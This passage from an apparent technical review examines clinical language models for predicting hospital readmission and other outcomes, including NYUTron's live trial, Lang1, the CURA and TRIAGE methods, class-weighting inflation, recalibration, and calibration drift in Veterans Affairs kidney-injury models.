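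Zhu and colleagues also asked five clinicians to rate the explanations that the best language models gave for their predictions. Of the four tasks they rated, predicting readmission from discharge summaries got the lowest marks for its explanations, averaging 2.8 out of 5 for clinical accuracy and safety. On this same task, o3-mini-high had reached a ROC-AUC of 87.6. The clinicians found factual errors, such as a disease the patient did not have, in 28% of 60 false alarms across the tasks, and a nurse who saw only the score could not notice these errors.

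## NYUTron: a hospital language model tested on live discharges

Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, trained NYUTron, a language model, on the system's clinical notes and then fine-tuned it to predict readmission and four other outcomes. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested it on old records, compared it with physicians, and finally ran it on more than 29,000 live discharges. It ranked patients in the live test by readmission risk almost as well as it had ranked past patients. But it flagged nearly half of them as likely to be readmitted, and the trial did not measure whether any patient benefited.

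### Training on a hospital's own notes

NYUTron is far smaller than CPLLM, which adapts a large general model to lists of codes. NYUTron has 109 million parameters and learned language only from clinical notes. Jiang and colleagues gathered 7.25 million notes on 387,144 patients, written at four NYU Langone hospitals between 2011 and 2020. As with ClinicalBERT, the network first learned to fill in hidden words, which took three weeks on 24 graphics cards. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task.

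| Task | Input | ROC-AUC on later patients | Reported gain over a conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge note | 79.9 | 5.4% |
| Death in hospital | Admission note | 94.9 | 7.4% |
| Length of stay, in four bands | Admission note | 78.7 | 12.3% |
| Denial of the insurance claim | Admission note | 87.2 | 14.7% |
| Charlson comorbidity index | Admission note | 89.4 | no comparison |

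The conventional models were tree-based and had much less information than NYUTron. The readmission model had only the four facts in the LACE index. The model for death in hospital lacked several standard inputs, such as urine output and the coma score, because the researchers could not extract them from the records. NYUTron's gains therefore show the value of using the notes, but a conventional model with more inputs might have performed closer to NYUTron.

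Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned other language models on the same readmission labels. Models trained on books, Wikipedia and biomedical papers scored 2.4 to 3.2 points below NYUTron. GatorTron, whose training text included notes from the University of Florida, matched NYUTron with a score of 80.1. Training on clinical text helped, but which hospital the text came from made little difference when the models were fine-tuned on about 390,000 labelled discharges. With only 1,000 labelled discharges, NYUTron did better than GatorTron but no better than the LACE-based model, so a small hospital with few labelled cases might gain nothing from using a language model instead.

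NYUTron, like ClinicalBERT, can process only 512 word fragments at once. Its software discards the rest of a longer note, whereas ClinicalBERT scores the note in pieces. Performance fell when Jiang and colleagues shortened long notes further, so the discarded text probably contains useful information.

### Held-out patients, later patients and six physicians

On held-out discharges from the same years as the training data, NYUTron had a ROC-AUC of 84.1. On discharges from June to December 2021, after the training period, its ROC-AUC was 80.2. The LACE-based model's ROC-AUC fell less between the two tests. Language models may be more sensitive to changes over time because they depend on how doctors write as well as on how ill patients are.

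Jiang and colleagues gave 20 discharge notes to three attending neurosurgeons, two neurosurgery residents and an intensive care resident, and asked them to predict whether each patient would return within 30 days. Eleven of the 20 had returned. The median physician identified half of them and NYUTron identified nine. Both had a false positive rate of 11%, or one false alarm among the nine patients who had not returned.

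This is weak evidence that NYUTron predicts better than doctors. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for nine out of 11 runs from about 48% to 98%. The notes came from the easier test set, and 55% of the patients had returned, compared with about 11% in practice. The physicians were not told how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. The researchers, however, had set NYUTron's threshold at a predicted risk of 7% so that it would catch at least 80% of returning patients. That choice of threshold may explain part of NYUTron's higher sensitivity.

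### The live test

From January to April 2022, the hospital's record system sent each discharge note to NYUTron when a doctor signed it. The model scored 29,286 discharges, and 3,271 patients (11.17%) returned within 30 days. The model's ROC-AUC was 78.7, its sensitivity was 82.3% and its PPV was 20.58%. The other counts in the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Returned within 30 days | Did not return | Total |
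|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,692 | about 10,390 | about 13,080 |
| Not flagged | 579 | about 15,630 | about 16,210 |
| Total | 3,271 | 26,015 | 29,286 |

NYUTron flagged about 4.9 patients for each readmission it found. It flagged 45% of all discharges, or about 109 patients a day. Its false positive rate was 40%, versus 11% in the comparison with physicians at the same threshold.

Whether 4.9 flags per readmission is acceptable depends on the cost of follow-up. A 7% threshold makes sense if the hospital would accept about 13 needless follow-ups to reach one returning patient, as it might if each follow-up were an automated text message. At this threshold, net benefit is 0.065, compared with 0.045 for flagging everyone. For the hospital in the earlier example, which would accept only four needless calls, the same flags would have a net benefit of just 0.003. That hospital would need a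 higher threshold, but Jiang and colleagues do not report sensitivity or PPV at any other threshold for the live discharges.

A live test like this is mainly useful for showing whether the predictor works with the data it will actually receive. A broken data feed would cause missing scores or a sudden shift in scores, while a change in the patients would show up as a different base rate or a lower ROC-AUC. NYUTron's software had to strip web formatting code from live notes before scoring them, a step that Jiang and colleagues do not describe for the archived notes. The small drop in ROC-AUC, from about 80 to 78.7, suggests that the data feed worked and that the patients had not changed much.

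NYUTron cannot produce a score until a doctor signs the discharge note, so a live test can also reveal delays caused by late notes. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often doctors signed after the patient had left. They suggest that doctors could take care not to discharge high-risk patients too early, but doctors would need the score while the patient is still in hospital.

In a silent test, staff do not act on the predictions, so the test cannot show whether they improve care. This trial may not have been silent, however. Jiang and colleagues call it non-interventional, but they also describe the software as emailing each result to the signing physician. If physicians received these emails during the trial and prevented some readmissions, the measured PPV would be too low. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not detect such an effect.

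It is also uncertain how well calibrated NYUTron was on the live discharges. Jiang and colleagues describe it as well calibrated, but they divided every predicted probability by the largest one before plotting the results. Unless the largest was close to 100%, the plot does not show how well the original probabilities matched the outcomes.

### How many readmissions were preventable

After the trial, physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had predicted. Two reviewers compared each patient's discharge note with the admission note from the return visit, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers classed 61 of the readmissions as unplanned, 50 as the kind that Medicare penalises, and 27 as preventable. Three of those 27 patients had returned with *Clostridioides difficile*, a contagious bowel infection that patients often catch in hospital.

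If 27% of all the readmissions NYUTron correctly predicted were preventable, it would have flagged about 18 patients for each preventable readmission. The true figure could be quite different, because the 100 cases reviewed were not typical. The researchers call them a random sample in the paper's main text, but according to the methods section they took the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring cases from each of the five largest departments. The reviewers also knew that every patient had returned, which can make a problem look more avoidable than it was at discharge. Even if a readmission was preventable, a follow-up programme might not have prevented it.

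The review also exposed a problem with NYUTron's training labels, which counted every return within 30 days, including planned ones. The planned readmissions in the review had an average predicted risk of 82%, compared with 32% for the unplanned ones. A nurse who phoned the highest-scoring patients first might therefore spend much of the day calling people who already had a return booked, such as for chemotherapy. Removing planned returns from the labels would address this, but the model would then need retraining and new tests.

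### Differences between hospitals and patients

NYUTron's ROC-AUC varied widely between departments. Jiang and colleagues found that it was 90 in neurology but only 68 in internal medicine, one of the hospital system's largest departments, and 64 for internal medicine's cancer patients. In tests at a Manhattan hospital and a Brooklyn hospital, models fine-tuned on discharges from the hospital where they were tested did better than models fine-tuned on discharges from the other.

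Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, examined these differences more closely. They started from NYUTron's pre-trained weights and fine-tuned the model on admission notes from four hospitals in the system. Admission notes are available days before discharge notes, which would give staff more time to act, but predictions from them seem to be weaker. ROC-AUC was 73.6 on patients from the second half of 2021, compared with NYUTron's 80. All of these patients were new to the model, which may account for some of the difference.

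The table compares one model fine-tuned on all four hospitals with separate models fine-tuned on each. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, so 0.20 means an average gap of 20 percentage points.

| Hospital | Local notes for fine-tuning | ROC-AUC, shared model | ROC-AUC, local model | Calibration error, shared model | Calibration error, local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
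| 1 | 102,275 | 74.6 | 74.0 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

At Hospital 4, the shared model ranked later patients by readmission risk hardly better than chance. It had reached 70.9 there on patients from the training years, so a test on randomly held-out records would not have revealed the failure. Perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, was almost the same at all four hospitals, so it would not have revealed the failure either.

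Rahman and colleagues report that local fine-tuning changed ROC-AUC by −0.9%, 0.3%, 2.4% and 11.7% in relative terms at Hospitals 1 to 4. Even after the gain at Hospital 4, its ROC-AUC was only 57, still too low to be of much use. Calibration improved more clearly, with lower error at three of the four hospitals. For the two smallest hospitals, Rahman and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on about 100,000 notes from across the system that resembled the local ones, but this lowered ROC-AUC on later patients at both. They give no confidence intervals for individual hospitals, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

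The shared model was also weakest for the patients readmission programmes most want to reach. ROC-AUC was 65 for patients over 60 and 81 for those aged 18 to 35. It fell from 75 for patients with few chronic diseases to 58 for those with the most. One likely reason is that much of a predictor's overall ROC-AUC comes from separating old, sick patients from young, healthy ones, which it can't do in a group where everyone is old and sick. A programme for elderly heart failure patients should therefore test the predictor on that group.

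Relative to chance, the model was much better at finding readmissions among the healthiest patients than among the sickest. Its PR-AUC was 24 for the healthiest group, which had a base rate of 9%, and 43 for the sickest, which had a base rate of 33%. Rahman and colleagues suggest, based on the higher PR-AUC, that the model was comparatively good at finding readmissions among the sickest patients, but this does not account for the difference in base rates.

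The differences between racial groups were mostly smaller. The ROC-AUC was 71.7 for Black patients and 72.7 for white patients. It was 57.8 for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, but the fine-tuning data contained only 704 of their notes.

### Hospital-trained models against general ones

Two years after NYUTron, several of the same researchers tested whether hospitals still needed their own models. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built Lang1, a family of models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained it on NYU Langone notes from 2003 to 2023 and a larger amount of internet text, then compared it with general models on versions of NYUTron's five tasks, using patients from 2024.

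Without fine-tuning, no model, including Lang1, had a ROC-AUC above 72 on any task except predicting death in hospital, where the best reached 94. Lang1's 1-billion-parameter version scored 48 on readmission, slightly worse than chance, despite its training on hospital notes. After fine-tuning on readmission labels, it scored about 77, compared with 72 for a fine-tuned general model of the same size, Llama 3.2. Across the five tasks, it beat the fine-tuned general models, including one with 70 billion parameters, by 3.6 to 6.8 points. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) had already found that clinical models did better than general ones that took similar amounts of computing to train.

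Some features of the comparison put the general models at a disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues cut notes to 512 tokens (word fragments) for fine-tuning, although larger models can process much more. They trained only a small set of weights added to the 70-billion-parameter model, but all the weights in Lang1. OpenAI's GPT-4o did not provide probabilities, so they asked it each question ten times and counted the answers, which allows only coarse scores. GPT-4o and the other general models are also now several generations old.

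Later results are mixed. In the small study by Zhu and colleagues, general models did better when the input was discharge summaries. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical language model that predicted 30-day readmission without training on the task. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.65 and 0.69, the same range as conventional models trained for the task, but the trained models did better on several other operational outcomes. A hospital choosing between a general model and its own would need to compare current versions of both on its recent patients.

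Lang1 also gives a clearer test of transfer to another health system. On records of intensive care patients in Boston, the version fine-tuned in New York scored 66.4 on readmission, and one fine-tuned on the Boston records scored 67.7. The difference is within the margin of error, so fine-tuning in New York instead of Boston lowered the score little, if at all. But both scores are about ten points below Lang1's result in New York. The Boston patients may be harder to rank by risk. If so, local fine-tuning would not raise performance to the level a hospital might expect from the published figure.

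Training the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 took 30 days on 64 graphics cards and cost about $180,000. Jiang and colleagues argue that a large health system can afford this and would gain control over when to update its model. NYUTron shows why updates matter. Its ROC-AUC for readmission was lower in late 2021 than in the training years, and lower again in 2024. All the tests of Lang1 used past records.

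### NYUTron in routine use

Public accounts agree that NYU Langone put NYUTron into use but differ on the details. NYU Langone Health's *NYUTron Designed to Smooth Hospital Operations for Better Patient Care* announced in 2023 that its hospitals were using the tool's readmission predictions to support doctors' judgement. Fox, in *NYU Langone Health LLM can predict hospital readmissions*, described the tool as still in testing but deployed at three hospitals. NVIDIA, the chipmaker that helped develop NYUTron, said it was deployed at six inpatient facilities. Fox and NVIDIA both reported that the model had scored about 50,000 discharges and that physicians received its predictions by email. None of these accounts explains what physicians did with the emails or whether they kept reading them.

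The announcement also misdescribes the model's accuracy, stating that NYUTron could predict 80% of the patients who were readmitted and estimated 79% of patients' actual length of stay. These figures match the ROC-AUCs of 79.9 and 78.7, which are not percentages of patients. The live sensitivity happened to be close to 80%, but a physician could easily take the claim to mean that a flagged patient has an 80% chance of returning, when the chance in the live test was 21%.

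Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the ultimate validation of NYUTron must come from randomised trials of care based on its predictions. Fox and NVIDIA reported that the team was planning such a trial for readmission. The 2025 paper on Lang1 includes no results from that trial.

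## CURA: why fine-tuned language models can give unreliable probabilities

Neither CPLLM nor NYUTron comes with good evidence that its probabilities match what happens to patients. CURA (Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment) is a training method meant to make the probabilities of fine-tuned clinical language models more reliable. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on five prediction tasks, none of them readmission, and it improved the probabilities on all five. The improved probabilities still scored worse than giving every patient the average risk. A likely reason is a common training practice that inflates predicted risk by a predictable amount. Developers can often reverse the inflation with simple arithmetic.

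### How training leads to overconfidence

Like CPLLM, most fine-tuned predictors get their probabilities from a classification layer. Training reduces a penalty called the log loss, which on new patients is lowest on average when the probabilities are correct. But training reduces the loss on the training patients, and a network with hundreds of millions of parameters can partly memorise them. Once the network can separate the training patients who died from those who survived, it can reduce the loss further only by moving its predictions towards 100% for those who died and 0% for the rest.

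Suppose some patients have a true risk of death of 90%. For a training patient who died, raising the prediction from 90% to 99% cuts the penalty from 0.11 to 0.01. But among new patients with the same risk, one in ten survives, so the same change raises the average penalty from 0.33 to 0.47. Memorising the training data in this way is called overfitting, and it causes overconfidence, meaning predictions too close to 0% or 100%. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each language model for five passes through the data without stopping early, and most of their baseline's predictions for death within seven days were close to certainty.

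### Extra weight on rare events

Developers often worry that a model will ignore a rare event, because if 1% of patients have the event, predicting "no" for everyone is right 99% of the time. To prevent this, many multiply the penalty for patients who have the event by a weight w. Repeating each of those patients w times in the training data changes the average loss in the same way.

The effect on the probabilities follows from the loss. For patients with true risk q who get the prediction p, the average weighted loss is

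L(p) = −w × q × log p − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when wq/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With a weight of 9, a model that learns this perfectly reports a true risk of 10% as 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or 50%. It reports 1% as 8% and 30% as 79%. In terms of odds, the formula is simpler:

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q)

Weighting multiplies every patient's odds by w, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Flagging everyone above 50% with this model selects the same patients as flagging everyone above a true risk of 10% with an unweighted one. A developer who wants to catch more events can therefore lower the unweighted model's threshold and keep the correct probabilities.

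The formula closely matches results on real data. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used logistic regression to predict ovarian cancer in women with a tumour. In the training data, 518 of 2,695 women had cancer, so balancing the two groups is equivalent to a weight of about 4.2. By the formula, the log-odds should then be too high by log 4.2, or 1.44. The measured excess was between 1.32 and 1.50, depending on the balancing method. ROC-AUC stayed at about 0.80 with or without balancing, and lowering the threshold of the unbalanced model gave sensitivity similar to that of the balanced models. At thresholds of 30% or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit.

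*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several kinds of model. Balancing never improved ROC-AUC overall, and it raised the Brier score by between 0.029 and 0.080.

None of these models was a fine-tuned language model. Balancing might help fine-tuned language models more, because neural networks learn from small batches of examples. If 0.88% of patients die, about three in four random batches of 32 patients contain no deaths, which could slow learning. This could justify balanced batches during training, but the developer would still have to correct the probabilities afterwards.

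Developers who check only the ranking will not notice the inflation. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews a popular balancing method that creates artificial patients with the event by blending data from real ones. None of the 71 empirical studies it covers reported a calibration measure. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) cites a review of small clinical language models in which none of 11 studies reported a calibration error. Even developers who care about calibration can miss the problem. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside predictor whose developers avoided oversampling because it would distort the base rate, but instead weighted events about 22-fold, which distorts it in the same way.

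### How CURA changes the loss

CURA starts with ordinary fine-tuning of a language model on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, using an event-weighted log loss. Wang and colleagues then freeze the model and use it to convert each summary into a list of numbers. They train 32 small networks on these lists, adding two terms to the weighted loss, and average the networks' predictions.

The individual term compares the model's uncertainty with its error for each patient. Uncertainty u is the entropy of the predicted risk, scaled to be 0 at a prediction of 0% or 100% and 1 at a prediction of 50%. If a is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, the term is proportional to

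−(1 − a) × log u − a × log(1 − u)

A predicted risk of 1% has an uncertainty of 0.08. The individual term is then about 0.1 if the patient survives and about 2.5 if the patient dies, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. The log loss is lowest at the correct probability, but for patients with a true risk of 5%, the individual term on its own is lowest at a prediction of about 0.4%. Event weighting pushes low predictions up, so the two distortions may partly cancel out.

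For the neighbourhood term, CURA finds the 100 or 200 training patients whose lists of numbers are most similar to each patient's and calculates the share who had the event. The term then pulls the prediction towards that share, most strongly where the neighbours' outcomes are mixed. Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to replacing the label of 0 or 1 with a value slightly closer to the neighbours' event rate. At the strength they chose, the label moves by at most about half a percentage point. Surprisingly, this small change lowered the Brier score for death within seven days from 0.032 to 0.023 without the individual term.

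### CURA against the average risk

The table shows the results for BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical papers. The fourth column shows b(1 − b), the Brier score from predicting the base rate b for every patient.

| Outcome | Base rate | ROC-AUC, baseline and CURA | Brier, average risk for all | Brier, baseline | Brier, CURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.852, 0.892 | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
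| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.881, 0.890 | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.621, 0.641 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| More than a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.579, 0.584 | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.587, 0.594 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

CURA had a lower (better) Brier score than the baseline on every task, but a higher one than predicting the average risk for every patient. On the first two tasks, CURA ranks patients well enough that it should easily beat the average risk, so its probabilities must be badly off. Log loss shows the same pattern. For death within seven days, the log loss is about 0.050 for the average risk, 0.075 for CURA and 0.120 for the baseline.

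The baseline used event weighting, which probably explains part of its poor score. Wang and colleagues do not state the weight. If they balanced the two groups, the weight for death within seven days was about 113, and a patient of average risk would get a prediction of 50%. They compared CURA with two methods that average many predictions, but averaging inflated predictions does not remove the inflation. They did not test recalibration.

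Logistic recalibration, which shifts and scales the log-odds, would almost certainly have closed the gap in log loss. Scaling the log-odds by zero and choosing the right shift would give everyone the average risk, which has a log loss of 0.050, so the best fit can't do worse than that on the data used for fitting. With about 323,000 hospital stays available, the result on new patients should be nearly the same.

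Recalibration can't improve ranking, but CURA sometimes did. For predictions of death within seven days, it raised ROC-AUC by 0.04 with BioGPT, and the individual term alone accounted for all of the rise. With ClinicalBERT and BioClinicalBERT, ROC-AUC changed by at most 0.001. A developer who found that CURA improved ranking could use it and then recalibrate.

Wang and colleagues also report that CURA gave false reassurance to fewer patients on four of the five tasks. They count a patient who had the event as falsely reassured if both the predicted risk and the uncertainty were below 0.1. They calculate uncertainty from the predicted risk alone, so this means a predicted risk below about 1.3%, which is higher than the average risk of death within seven days. A model that raised every predicted risk above 1.3% would score perfectly on this measure, so a low rate of false reassurance is not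 evidence of good calibration.

Three of the tasks also have a practical problem, because by the time a doctor writes the discharge summary, the hospital normally knows whether the patient died there, how long they spent in intensive care and when they left.

### Probabilities from tokens and from words

A language model can also estimate a patient's risk without a classification layer. Developers can ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two answer tokens, or they can ask the model to write the risk as a number, such as "15%".

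*TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on intensive care records. When asked to write down a risk of death without reasoning first, two open models mostly gave a few round values. Seven values covered 75% of the answers from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, and 87% of those from the smaller Qwen3-14B. Patients with the same value cannot be ranked against each other. Token probabilities were much finer. Those from gpt-oss-120b took 1,375 distinct values, compared with 55 for its written answers.

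Token probabilities are also easier to train than written percentages. Fine-tuning on the answer token reduces the same log loss that a classification layer uses. A written percentage has no equivalent label, because the record shows only whether the patient died. Training the model to write "0%" or "100%" according to the outcome would teach it to be overconfident. Reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored, can train written probabilities, but the signal is less direct.

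Token probabilities can become useless when a model reasons before answering. When gpt-oss-120b wrote out its reasoning first, it gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 99.98% for every one of 3,228 patients. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, such as that the patient would probably die, and the answer token repeated it. Jang and colleagues call this *risk polarization*. They also found that the model could produce convincing reasoning for death in one run and for survival in another, from the same patient's record. Running the model many times and counting its answers recovers some of the lost detail, but it took about 30 runs per patient to rank patients better than a single probability written by the model did.

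Written probabilities can be better calibrated than token probabilities. On one dataset, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote probabilities with a mean calibration error of 0.085 without any training on the task, while the token probabilities of a small model that Jang and colleagues had fine-tuned had an error of 0.190. On a sepsis dataset with a base rate of 4%, however, GPT-5.1's error was 0.161, so it greatly overestimated the risk on average.

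### TRIAGE and the missing comparison

In TRIAGE, a method proposed by Jang and colleagues, the model writes one set of reasons for each possible outcome and then answers immediately, without first stating a verdict. They first fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on examples of such reasoning. They then trained it using both reinforcement learning, to score patients who had the event higher than patients who did not, and a log loss on the answer token.

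Across five datasets, four on death in hospital and one on sepsis, the second stage reduced the mean calibration error from 0.180 to 0.038 and the mean Brier score from 0.138 to 0.077. Predicting the average risk for everyone would have given a mean Brier score of 0.107. On every dataset, the model did worse than this simple method after the first stage and better after the second.

Jang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to reinforcement learning, but they changed the mix of patients at the same time. The first stage used batches with equal numbers of patients with and without the event. The second used the true proportions, except that they tripled the number of sepsis cases. At a base rate of 13%, balanced batches overweight events by a factor of more than 6, so switching to the true mix should by itself greatly improve calibration. They don't report results for the first-stage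 model with the true mix or after recalibration, so the contribution of reinforcement learning remains unclear.

The average also obscures a weak result on sepsis, where TRIAGE's calibration error was 0.039 (3.9 percentage points) and only 4.0% of patients developed the condition. Calibration error, like PR-AUC, is hard to judge without the base rate.

### When the answer includes a hidden threshold

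Some developers ask a language model whether a patient's risk is high or low. The answer depends on both the patient's risk and the threshold the model uses to separate high from low. As in the biopsy example, the worse a missed case is compared with a false alarm, the lower that threshold should be.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether four models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families adjust their answers in this way. They gave the models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. When no costs were stated, every model tended to answer "high", wrongly flagging between 51% and 72% of the women without diabetes.

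Liu and colleagues then told the models how much worse one kind of error was than the other, using 11 ratios and three wordings. The probability of "high" should rise when missed cases are described as worse and fall when false alarms are described as worse. In the main test, only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording shifted correctly in both cases. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the instruction was rephrased.

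The models did contain the information needed for a good prediction, because a simple classifier applied to their internal activity ranked the women with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.83, about as well as conventional methods. These are older models with no fine-tuning for the task, so newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, a hospital should not treat the token probability of "high" as a probability of diabetes. It is safer to get a calibrated risk from the model and apply the threshold separately.

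### Recalibration and the data it needs

Logistic recalibration replaces each patient's log-odds with

new log-odds = intercept + slope × old log-odds

The intercept corrects risks that are too high or too low overall. If a developer weighted events nine times as heavily as non-events in training and the model learned the weighted risks exactly, the right intercept is −log 9, or about −2.2, with a slope of 1. This changes a predicted risk of 50% to 10%. The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. An overfitted model needs a slope below 1, which moves predictions away from 0% and 100%.

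Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature. This is the same as choosing a slope with the intercept fixed at zero, so it can reduce overconfidence but can't undo event weighting. A prediction of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 50% at any temperature. Li used the method on a model that classifies clinical trial results. A temperature of 1.34, fitted on 654 examples, lowered the calibration error from 0.037 to 0.017. In a two-outcome task, that temperature would turn a prediction of 95% into 90%. Three more flexible methods that Li tried did slightly worse on held-out examples.

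Isotonic regression assumes only that risk does not fall as the score rises. It sorts patients by score and calculates the event rate at each level. Wherever the rate falls as the score rises, it merges neighbouring levels until the rates no longer fall. The resulting step function can follow an irregular pattern, but each step depends on the few patients in it. Merging also gives patients with different scores the same risk, which loses some of the ranking.

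All three methods need data from patients who were not in the training set, whose outcomes are known, and whose base rate matches that of the patients the hospital will score. The number of events, such as readmissions or deaths, matters more than the number of patients. With 1,000 discharges and a readmission rate of 15%, a hospital can estimate the intercept precisely enough to get the odds within about 20%. With only nine deaths in 1,000 discharges, the odds could be wrong by almost a factor of two in either direction. The hospital should check the result on a separate set of patients.

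Even with plenty of data, recalibration can't recover differences between patients that the scores no longer contain, as when reasoning pushes nearly every prediction to the same extreme. It can also make risks right on average while leaving them too high for one group and too low for another. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which models trained on balanced data stayed miscalibrated after standard recalibration. One possible reason is that some balancing methods discard real patients or invent artificial ones, which can change more than the odds of the outcome.

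A useless model can also be well calibrated. Li tested a tree-based readmission predictor on 6,998 hospital stays of patients with diabetes. Its calibration error was 0.007 and its ROC-AUC for readmission within 30 days was 0.66. Predicting the average rates for every patient gave a lower calibration error, 0.002, but a ROC-AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. A hospital that recalibrates a model before release may have to recalibrate it again later, because patients, treatments and records change.

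## Veterans Affairs kidney-injury models: how calibration drifts after release

A predictor can be well calibrated at release and badly calibrated a few years later, even if nobody changes the software. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) measured this *calibration drift* over nine years in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The models kept ranking patients about as well as before but increasingly overestimated their risk of acute kidney injury.

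### Nine years of predictions

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Many patients develop it in hospital, for example after surgery or from drugs that damage the kidneys. Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict it, using data from 2003 admissions to VA hospitals across the country. Their methods included logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. They tested each model on admissions from the next nine years. Because they used past records, staff could not have caused the calibration drift by acting on the predictions.

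*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that ROC-AUC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that still put the average risk at 7.7% would predict 77 cases per 1,000 admissions when only 62 occurred.

All seven models overestimated risk. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. In the thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) found a similar pattern in models that predict death within 30 days of admission, except that a regression that penalised large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. Davis concluded that regression models need more frequent checks and updates.

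That advice may not hold for readmission, so a hospital cannot assume that one type of model is safe from drift. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a readmission study in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope close to 1 on later patients. Tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, so their predictions were slightly too extreme, and neural networks underestimated risk in the highest-risk groups.

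### How ranking holds while probabilities go wrong

If better care cuts every patient's odds of kidney injury by the same factor, the ranking and ROC-AUC stay the same, but every prediction becomes too high. The fall from 7.7% to 6.2% cuts the odds by about 21%. If it applied equally to everyone, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have an actual risk of about 16.5%. A hospital with a 20% treatment threshold accepts four needless treatments for each patient who needs one, but at that predicted risk it would give about five.

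EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues describe how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Patients had become older on average, while anaesthesia and surgery had improved. ROC-AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only ROC-AUC would have missed the drift.

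### Four causes of drift

The table gives invented examples for a readmission predictor.

| What changes | Example | Effect on predictions | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | A new home-visit service lowers everyone's risk | Too high by a similar factor for all | Recalibrate |
| Patients | The hospital opens a cancer unit | Wrong for patients the model has rarely seen | Retrain with the new patients |
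| Care | A new drug prevents readmissions for heart failure only | Too high for heart failure | Retrain |
| Recording | Staff begin ordering a blood test for everyone, not just for patients who worry them | Wrong wherever having the test used to signal concern | Correct the input or retrain |

Several kinds of change usually happen together. VA patients became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. These changes would normally raise the rate of kidney injury, but it fell, so changes in care or recording probably contributed. Davis and colleagues linked the models' growing overestimates to the falling rate, and the differences between model types to changes in how strongly each patient characteristic predicted kidney injury.

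Calibration can also worsen while the base rate stays the same, so monitoring the overall event rate can miss the change. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* followed one model through later waves of COVID-19. In the Delta wave, patients were younger and had fewer other diseases, but 13.8% developed kidney injury, almost the same as the original 13.7%. ROC-AUC stayed at 0.78. The model's calibration index, where higher is worse, rose from 0.02 to 0.08, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

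Changes in how staff record data are easy to overlook because the patients may be no different. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term *clinical presence shift* for changes in practice that alter what staff record and when. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model may perform worse when staff measure its inputs more carefully than in the development data.

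### Changes particular to language models

A language model depends on wording as well as facts, so it can drift in more ways. For example, NYUTron reads only the first 512 word fragments of a note, so a new template that opens with a page of standard text could push the useful part past that limit. Models that read whole records may cope better. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, padded the records of 300 hospital patients with standard text and had language models summarise each stay. The padding made little difference even when it filled half the record.

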